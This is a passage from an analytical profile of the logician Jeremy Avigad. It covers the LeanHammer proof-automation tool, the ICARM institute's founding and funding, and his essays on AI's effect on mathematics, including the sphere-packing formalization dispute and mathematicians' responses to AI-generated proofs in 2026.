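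4. For the other direction, suppose that y divides x. Zipperposition fails with the top 16 facts, so Aesop tries the 18th, that two numbers are equal if each divides the other. Now y must divide gcd(x, y), which Zipperposition and Duper can prove, and gcd(x, y) must divide y, which is the fourth fact on the list.

The same proof has to be found twice because Lean's kernel can check proofs from Duper but not from Zipperposition. Clune, Yicheng Qian, Alexander Bentkamp and Avigad developed Duper and published it in 2024. It is a weaker prover than Zipperposition and needs its help. In *Lean-auto* (2025), Qian, Clune, Clark Barrett and Avigad tried Duper without Lean-auto's translation on 512 Mathlib theorems. It solved 8.2 percent of them and got stuck on seven for more than five minutes each. Duper is much more dependable with a short list of the right facts. When Zhu and colleagues tested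 the outside prover without Aesop, only 1.2 percent of theorems had a Zipperposition proof that Duper could not rebuild.

LeanPremise turns the goal and each fact into vectors, u and v, and ranks the facts by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, u·v/(|u||v|). It was trained on about 5.8 million pairs, each made up of a goal from a theorem and a fact from that theorem's proof. Training brings the two vectors in a pair closer together and moves the goal's vector away from those of facts the proof didn't use. The pairs include facts that a tactic used without the author naming them, since a hammer needs to find those too.

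For the main test, Zhu and colleagues held back 500 Mathlib theorems from training. They ran LeanHammer in four configurations and counted a theorem as proved if any configuration succeeded.

| Source of the facts | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 16.9% |
| ReProver, an earlier neural selector | 22.3% |
| MePo, a non-neural selector from Isabelle's Sledgehammer | 27.5% |
| LeanPremise | 33.3% |
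| LeanPremise or MePo, whichever succeeded | 37.6% |
| The human-written proof | 43.0% |

LeanPremise led to about a fifth more proofs than MePo, an older method that doesn't use a neural network. Zhu and colleagues tuned MePo's settings on the test data, which gave it an advantage, but its Lean version was still a prototype. ReProver did worse than MePo, although it is a neural network more than twice the size of LeanPremise. The most likely reason is that ReProver was trained to select facts for the next step, while a hammer has to finish the whole proof.

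LeanHammer failed on more than half of the theorems even when given the facts from the human-written proof, so better selection can help only to a limited extent. Some goals use features of Lean's type theory that Lean-auto cannot translate, and others need arithmetic or induction, which the provers handle badly. Nearly all the theorems it did prove had human proofs of one or two lines. On six Lean projects outside Mathlib, the default configuration proved an average of 14.9 percent of theorems with no facts, 20.7 percent with LeanPremise and 26.1 percent with the right facts. The gain from LeanPremise was small but reassuring, because it had trained only on Mathlib.

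LeanHammer is modest compared with the AI systems that were writing very long Lean proofs by 2026. But it took under seven seconds per theorem on average, and an AI system can call it like any other tactic to fill small gaps in a proof.

### Theorem proving and AI safety

Soon after the Hoskinson Center opened, someone posted *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?* on an AI alignment forum. The post's case for optimism is that mathematics already helps people understand the software and machines they build, so better tools for proving things might help them understand what an AI system is trying to do.

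The questioner also worried that nobody can say in advance which problems superhuman mathematical reasoning would solve, and that these might include how to pursue goals effectively in the real world. Mathematical results are precise and build on one another, so a system that learns to predict what follows from what might learn to sustain a long train of thought, which the language models of the time did poorly. One person answered the question with "Unlikely" and a link to an argument elsewhere.

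The verification work for StarkWare supports a limited version of the hope, since it shows that one can prove useful things about software, presumably including some of the software around an AI system. But a proof needs an exact statement, and nobody knows how to state exactly that an AI system has good motives.

The questioner could also have given a more concrete reason to worry. A proof assistant can mark any number of attempts right or wrong without human help, which makes it well suited to training AI by trial and error. Zhu and colleagues cite several AI provers trained this way. The worry depends mainly on how far the resulting skill carries over to tasks outside mathematics, and the questioner mostly assumed that it would. LeanHammer is no evidence of that, since it only finds short proofs. The worry seems to apply more to developers who train general-purpose models on formal proofs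 than to the center's own tools, although those developers benefit from the libraries the center supports.

### A national institute

In June 2023 Avigad gave a talk and sat on a panel at a US National Academies workshop on using AI to assist mathematical reasoning. According to ICARM, the idea for a national institute arose that year in response to challenges that the workshop and its report had raised. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the funding on August 4, 2025, and the institute opened on September 1 as a three-year pilot. On the day of the announcement Patrick Massot, who had recently spent a year in Pittsburgh, wrote in Ballard's *Discussion* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat site, that Avigad had put "an insane amount of work" into the institute.

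According to NSF's award record, *Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics*, the grant runs until the end of August 2028 and has an estimated total of $6.6 million, of which NSF has committed $4.1 million. The Simons Foundation, a private funder of science and mathematics, provides additional support, according to Perkins's *New NSF Institute at CMU Will Help Mathematicians Harness AI*.

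ICARM's NSF grant comes to about $2.2 million a year. An established mathematics institute at Brown gets about 50 percent more, $16.5 million over five years, according to Brown University's *National Science Foundation renews Brown’s national mathematics institute with $16.5 million* (2025). Hoskinson's gift was three times the size of ICARM's grant, but if Carnegie Mellon invested all of it as an endowment and spent a typical 4 or 5 percent a year, the center would have $800,000 to $1 million annually.

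ICARM exists mainly to help mathematicians elsewhere use new technology, whereas the Hoskinson Center mostly supports research by its own members and visitors. ICARM also has a wider technical scope, covering automated reasoning and neural AI as well as proof assistants. In Johndrow's *From Proof to Program*, Heule recommends automated systems when there are millions of cases to check, and interactive ones like Lean when a proof needs insight and structure. Welleck values language models for their flexibility. LeanHammer is a small example of combining all three approaches.

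Avigad directs the institute, and Heule and Welleck are also among its leaders. The team includes Irina Gheorghiciuc and Michael Young from Carnegie Mellon's college of science, and researchers at the University of South Carolina and Georgia Gwinnett College. ICARM also employs what it calls innovation engineers, whose job, according to its *Innovation Engineers*, is to design tools and speed up the adoption of new technology. The institute advertised renewable one-year postdoctoral fellowships starting in August 2026.

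Mathematicians can propose workshops in any area where computational methods play a substantial part, according to ICARM's *Workshops*. ICARM ran the first, "Lean for PDEs", in October 2025 with the Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute in Berkeley. PDEs, or partial differential equations, describe how quantities such as heat vary over space and time. Experts on these equations spent a week working on them in Lean with people who knew how to formalize mathematics but often came from other fields. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, attended by video. He told Roberts (2026), in *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*, that he and a PDE expert could together write Lean code that neither could write alone.

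Buzzard had been using Lean for years, so his enthusiasm is not surprising. It would mean more if the PDE specialists kept using it. The NSF Mathematics Institutes' *Events* lists a later workshop, "Formalization for Physics", for November 4–6, 2026.

ICARM opened as the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, and Roberts still used that name in April 2026. But Johndrow, writing for the university the same year, calls it the "Institute for Computation and AI for Research in Mathematics". No change of name seems to have been announced, so the original is safer to use.

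As of December 2026, Avigad is ICARM's director and a professor in the philosophy and mathematical sciences departments. He probably still directs the Hoskinson Center. The center's website listed him as director in August 2025, after NSF announced ICARM's funding, and there is no sign of a successor.

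## His arguments about AI and mathematics

Avigad has set out his views on AI mainly in three essays, written between February 2025 and August 2026. In the first, he argues that people still need mathematics. He wrote the other two, about what will become of mathematicians, after AI systems had begun to prove research-level theorems.

Avigad (2025), in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, starts by distinguishing symbolic AI from neural AI. In symbolic AI, people write down the concepts and rules of inference, and a program applies them. In neural AI, a program adjusts the connections in a network of artificial neurons until it does well on examples, without being given written rules. To recognize faces, a symbolic program might use hand-written algorithms to find corners and edges and build up a description, while a neural program would learn from a large number of pictures.

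Symbolic AI was dominant in the second half of the twentieth century, but neural AI then overtook it in one field after another, including chess, language and vision. To researchers like Avigad, the change "felt like an existential threat". Herbert Simon, who co-wrote an early theorem-proving program, helped found Carnegie Mellon's computer science school and its philosophy department, but by the time Avigad wrote the essay, he could not find the word "logic" anywhere on the university's web pages about AI.

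Avigad takes seriously the possibility that mathematics is going out of date. People cannot keep track of much detail, so they simplify the world into equations. If a neural network can handle the detail directly, perhaps nobody needs the equations. He doubts that mathematicians can answer this by pointing to the beauty of their subject. They may enjoy abstract problems partly because abstraction is useful, and beauty would not explain why every child has to study mathematics for years.

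### The mayor's bridge

His main example is a mayor whose town needs a new bridge. The mayor asks ChatGPT to design one and gets instructions for the builders and attractive pictures for the council. So far nobody has needed mathematics, but the builders need exact lengths, angles and tolerances. The mayor has to say how much traffic the bridge should carry and how long it should last, and the council wants to know the cost. Since a collapse would be a disaster, engineers should also audit the calculations, at least until AI has a track record.

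One defence of mathematics is that people need it to tell an AI system what they want and to check what they get. Avigad thinks this defence "does not go far enough", because a town planning a bridge often doesn't know what it wants. The residents have to work out together whether the bridge should have footpaths or whether commercial traffic matters more, and whether its position will help some of them and harm others. They need ideas like cost, projection and likelihood to do this.

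Suppose one design saves 2,000 drivers four minutes a day each, and another saves 500 pedestrians twelve minutes each. The first saves 8,000 minutes a day and the second 6,000. ChatGPT can do the multiplication, but the council has to decide whether a pedestrian's minute counts the same as a driver's. If it counts for one and a half times as much, the second design's total rises to 9,000, which puts it ahead. Councillors who follow the arithmetic can see that they disagree about this weighting, but if they just accept a recommendation, they may never notice that there was a choice. Avigad's essay ends with a similar contrast between using AI to improve and better understand mathematical models and skipping the mathematics to take AI's conclusions on trust. He thinks the latter would mean people giving up control of their decisions.

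This is a good argument for teaching mathematics widely, but a weaker one for paying people to do research in it, since town councils don't need subjects like algebraic number theory. Avigad partly answers this objection in his August 2026 essay, where he says that we can usually trace even the most abstract questions back to counting, measuring and building things.

The part of the argument about checking has also changed since 2025, because people can now check a proof without understanding it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call the ordinary-language version of the proof mostly incomprehensible, but they see little doubt that the result is correct, because it came with a formal proof in Lean.

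Someone still has to understand the question, since Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the claim in words. (A public registry of verified results, which the mathematician Terence Tao announced in *Palomar* (2026), is meant to make such claims easier to judge. ICARM helped start the registry, and Avigad advises it.) Similarly, a flawless proof that a bridge can carry forty-tonne trucks is little use if the town forgot to ask about wind. The mayor's engineers could manage without following every calculation, but they would still need to know what the calculations were supposed to establish.

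### The sphere-packing dispute

A year later Avigad was more worried about his own profession. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes two events he was close to that winter.

In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student in Lausanne, and Maryna Viazovska began to formalize Viazovska's proof about packing equal spheres in eight dimensions. The best packing fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25 percent. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that any function with certain properties gives an upper bound on packing density. Viazovska found a function whose bound equals the density of a known packing, so no packing can be denser. The team wrote a detailed plan of the proof in ordinary language, called a blueprint, and opened the project to volunteers in June 2025.

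They were happy to use AI. That autumn the company Math, Inc. told them its system, Gauss, had filled thirty gaps in the project, including a version of an integral they had struggled with for months. Then, according to the Sphere Packing Project, the company went quiet. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American the company had too few people to both improve its system and work on Hariharan's project. On January 30, 2026, its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan and Avigad, by then Hariharan's doctoral adviser, in Pittsburgh. Han asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested doing the eight-dimensional case first, and Han said Gauss had already finished it.

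Matthew Ballard, a mathematician on the Lean side of the dispute, called this a "drive-by proving". Avigad worried that the company would take credit for almost two years of work by a team of mostly early-career researchers, and worried even more that it would declare the project finished. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so he considered the formal proof on its own "close to worthless". The team had wanted to understand the argument better and to build libraries that others could use.

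The two sides settled. The team and an ICARM engineer checked the code and announced the result jointly with the company. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) says only that the company "helped" to verify the result. The company also promised to help clean up the code, and in March Avigad described the community as "cautiously optimistic".

Cleaning up the code went badly. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026) that Gauss took the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000 in five days, and that a later pass cut it to 60,000. Some of Gauss's proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. In September the university's news office ran a story headlined *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains* (2026). Avigad and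 six co-authors wrote that by mid-October the team had found it better to discard the AI-generated code and start again, still with plenty of help from AI. They now said that Math, Inc. had "contributed nothing to mathematics" apart from demonstrating the technology.

That seems too harsh. In the spring Hariharan and colleagues, one of whom works for Math, Inc., credited Gauss with a general theorem they had planned but the sphere-packing proof didn't need. They also learned from the complete proof, clumsy as it was, that their definitions could support the theorem. And not everyone thinks a formal proof of an accepted theorem is nearly worthless. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that what matters to him about mathematics is its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization. But Avigad and his co-authors are right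 that the team didn't get the library it set out to make, because nobody wants to build on the 60,000 lines.

### First Proof and the March warning

The second event was First Proof, a test in which eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own research on February 5, 2026. They had already solved each one, with a proof of about five pages, but had not published the answers, so no AI system could have found them online. Two commercial systems did poorly. The mathematicians had also invited AI developers to submit solutions by February 13, and ICARM hosted the discussion. Experts judged one solution from an OpenAI model "completely correct and also quite beautiful". Google DeepMind's Aletheia did best, solving six of the ten problems correctly, which surprised Avigad.

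Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that in a later round, four AI systems between them got passing grades on seven of ten problems. This result does not show a one-point improvement on Aletheia, because the problems were new and the score combines several systems.

From these two events Avigad concluded that "AI will soon be able to prove theorems better than we can". He then considered why universities employ mathematicians. One reason is that some students enjoy mathematics enough to major in it, and they may enjoy it less if doing it means querying AI. Colleagues tell him that chess has survived computers, but he finds that "small comfort", because schools don't make every child play chess and few people can earn a living teaching it.

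A bigger reason is that mathematicians teach engineers, business students and computer scientists, who can already do much of their homework with AI. A department can move assessment into an exam room, but then it is testing students without tools they will have throughout their careers. Avigad expects engineering departments to stop sending students to mathematics departments if mathematicians don't teach them to solve problems with AI. He says that, as director of ICARM, he may be complicit in the disruption. He recommends that mathematicians "own" AI by helping to deploy and shape it, while making sure that students still acquire the basic intuitions. He writes much less in the essay about how to do that than about why it is urgent.

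### Dedekind and the other kinds of AI

By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) had announced solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing open problems. In his third essay, *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), Avigad calls such advances astounding. But he objects that mathematicians had begun to talk as if AI for mathematics meant only language models that prove theorems, which was "sucking the air out of the room".

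He uses the phrase much more broadly, to cover proof assistants and their libraries, solvers like the one that settled Keller's conjecture, and neural networks that find patterns in data or compute solutions to equations. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, also counts both symbolic and neural methods as AI. In 2025 Avigad worried that neural AI would make symbolic methods irrelevant. Now that neural systems use Lean to check their own work, he complains that a single application is getting nearly all the money and attention.

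Avigad admits that nothing else on his list has come close to the success of the theorem provers. He thinks this is partly because companies have spent orders of magnitude more money on the provers. That is plausible, but nobody knows how well the other methods would do with the same budget. The uses may not compete so much either, since an AI system that is good at proofs can probably also write the code for a solver.

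The essay's title comes from Richard Dedekind's 1888 essay on what numbers are and what they should be. Dedekind described the whole numbers by a starting element and a rule for getting from each number to the next, and proved that any two systems satisfying his axioms have the same structure. The numbers 1, 2, 3, … with the rule "add one" match 2, 4, 6, … with the rule "add two", so either system can serve as the whole numbers. On this view, only the relations between numbers matter, not what the numbers are made of.

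Avigad is less interested here in the theorem than in how people received that style of mathematics, which many disliked because it put abstract axioms ahead of explicit calculation. As late as 1964, the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel compared an abstract textbook's author to a pig loose in a beautiful garden, and feared that such abstraction would destroy mathematics by the end of the century. It didn't, and Avigad thinks the abstract approach won largely because it helped solve older, concrete problems. He now has more sympathy for its opponents, because he can see how personal the change must have felt.

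The comparison is a good warning against assuming that unfamiliar mathematics is bad. It is less reassuring about jobs, because Dedekind's methods gave mathematicians new things to think about but didn't replace their thinking.

The practical part of the essay is about younger researchers who have learned to build formal libraries, train neural networks and work with solvers. They often have to publish in computer science venues, and Avigad says those papers "count for nothing on job applications" in mathematics. Some have left for technology companies. He asks his colleagues to recognize this work as mathematics, and expects future doctoral students to need basic competence with the tools, just as they now learn some topology whether or not they will use it. He calls the question of how to get there secondary, but it matters a great deal to researchers applying for jobs now.

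### Are mathematicians competing with AI?

In the same essay Avigad says it is misguided to think of mathematicians as competing with AI, just as a driver isn't trying to outrun the car. This is in tension with his March warning, which was all about how AI compares with people and what that will mean for their jobs. The analogy also leaves out coachmen, who did compete with cars for work.

The two essays are partly compatible. In August he says the real danger of replacement is that other disciplines will turn to AI for the guidance they now get from mathematics, so he still expects competition for students and funding. But he rejects treating research as a race to prove theorems first. That is sensible advice for someone with a secure post, who can decide what to find interesting. But a department deciding whether to hire will compare mathematicians with AI whether or not the mathematicians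 see themselves as competing with it.

Avigad's solution is for mathematicians to invent new uses of AI, which he says nobody else has the expertise or inclination to do. This assumes that AI will not soon be able to invent them too. He was less sure of that in March, when he wrote that AI was moving towards the insights, analogies and generalizations on which mathematicians pride themselves.

### The autumn of 2026

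Avigad's forecast about theorem proving came true within about seven months. In March, six five-page proofs had surprised him. In early October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. It also lists the result that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours.

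One of the papers gives a faster way to multiply large numbers. The method children learn takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. The new algorithm takes slightly fewer than the roughly n log n steps that David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven achieved in 2019, which most experts believed was the best possible. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, had not checked most of the details but found the claim plausible. Harvey concludes that an automated system can now solve hard problems "far better than any human". The model had apparently found a result that specialists thought was false, so people had not already done the creative work of guessing the right answer.

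Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about learning Lean, reports that about 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code. By mid-November only three of OpenAI's papers had been retracted, all because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. But for many of the papers with code, nobody had yet systematically tested whether the code proved what the paper claimed.

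If "better" means finding correct proofs of hard theorems, Avigad was right, and it happened sooner than his essay suggests he expected. He and his co-authors call the mathematics in the release astonishing, but they call most of the write-ups impenetrable. They have similar doubts about a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced. Its model Claude wrote the proof, which is 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days. They think code like that will get little use, and that a poor formalization of known results is "worse than no formalization at all". They praise OpenAI's work on the unit-distance problem and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because mathematicians learned from those results and built on them.

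### Opposing views

On September 11, 2026, twenty-five Fields medalists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems. According to a summary by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they object that solving problems has only ever been a way to gain understanding and a rough measure of it. They warn that companies that treat solved problems as a score may establish whether statements are true faster than anyone can turn the results into ideas. The medalists also complain of hasty announcements that fail to credit earlier work. The Navier–Stokes proof had already led to a dispute of this kind. Scientific American reports that OpenAI used a method similar to that of the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, but denied that their work had influenced it.

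Avigad shares the medalists' view of what mathematics is for, but his emphasis differs. They mostly criticize companies, whereas in his August essay he mostly criticizes mathematicians' own habits. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied to the medalists in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that their objections "will not age well". Nguyen argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb. But mathematicians have also spent decades writing a simpler proof of that theorem, so they were evidently not satisfied with the original.

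Weinreich (2026) disagrees most sharply with Avigad, arguing in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that mathematicians should stop using AI altogether. Weinreich argues that people come to understand a proof by writing it, and that reading or "digesting" an AI system's proof is a poor substitute. Avigad made much the same point about formalization, which he said gives people a reason to spend time with an argument. But Avigad also wrote in March that "AI is here whether we like it or not". Weinreich calls this sort of view determinism, and answers that mathematicians still control whom they hire and what they publish. Departments could reserve posts for people who don't use AI, and journals could give credit to anyone who shows that they fully understand a result.

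Companies will go on producing proofs whatever departments do, so a boycott seems unlikely to stop them. It might still protect places where people learn to do mathematics themselves, and Avigad has no equally definite plan for that. Avigad and Weinreich both want the profession to change what it rewards, but Avigad would give more credit for work with the new tools and Weinreich would give less.

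Other mathematicians expect AI to surpass people at all of research. According to Weinreich, the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman has repeatedly predicted that AI will become robustly superhuman at mathematics, and has stopped taking graduate students because he cannot promise them a research career. Harvey doubts that people can be taken seriously as authors of research papers for much longer. If they are right, mathematicians will not stay employed for long by inventing new uses of AI, as Avigad wants them to do. His argument about the bridge would hold up better, because it does not depend on people being better at mathematics than machines. Even if AI could design a perfect bridge for any purpose, the town would still have to decide what the bridge was for.
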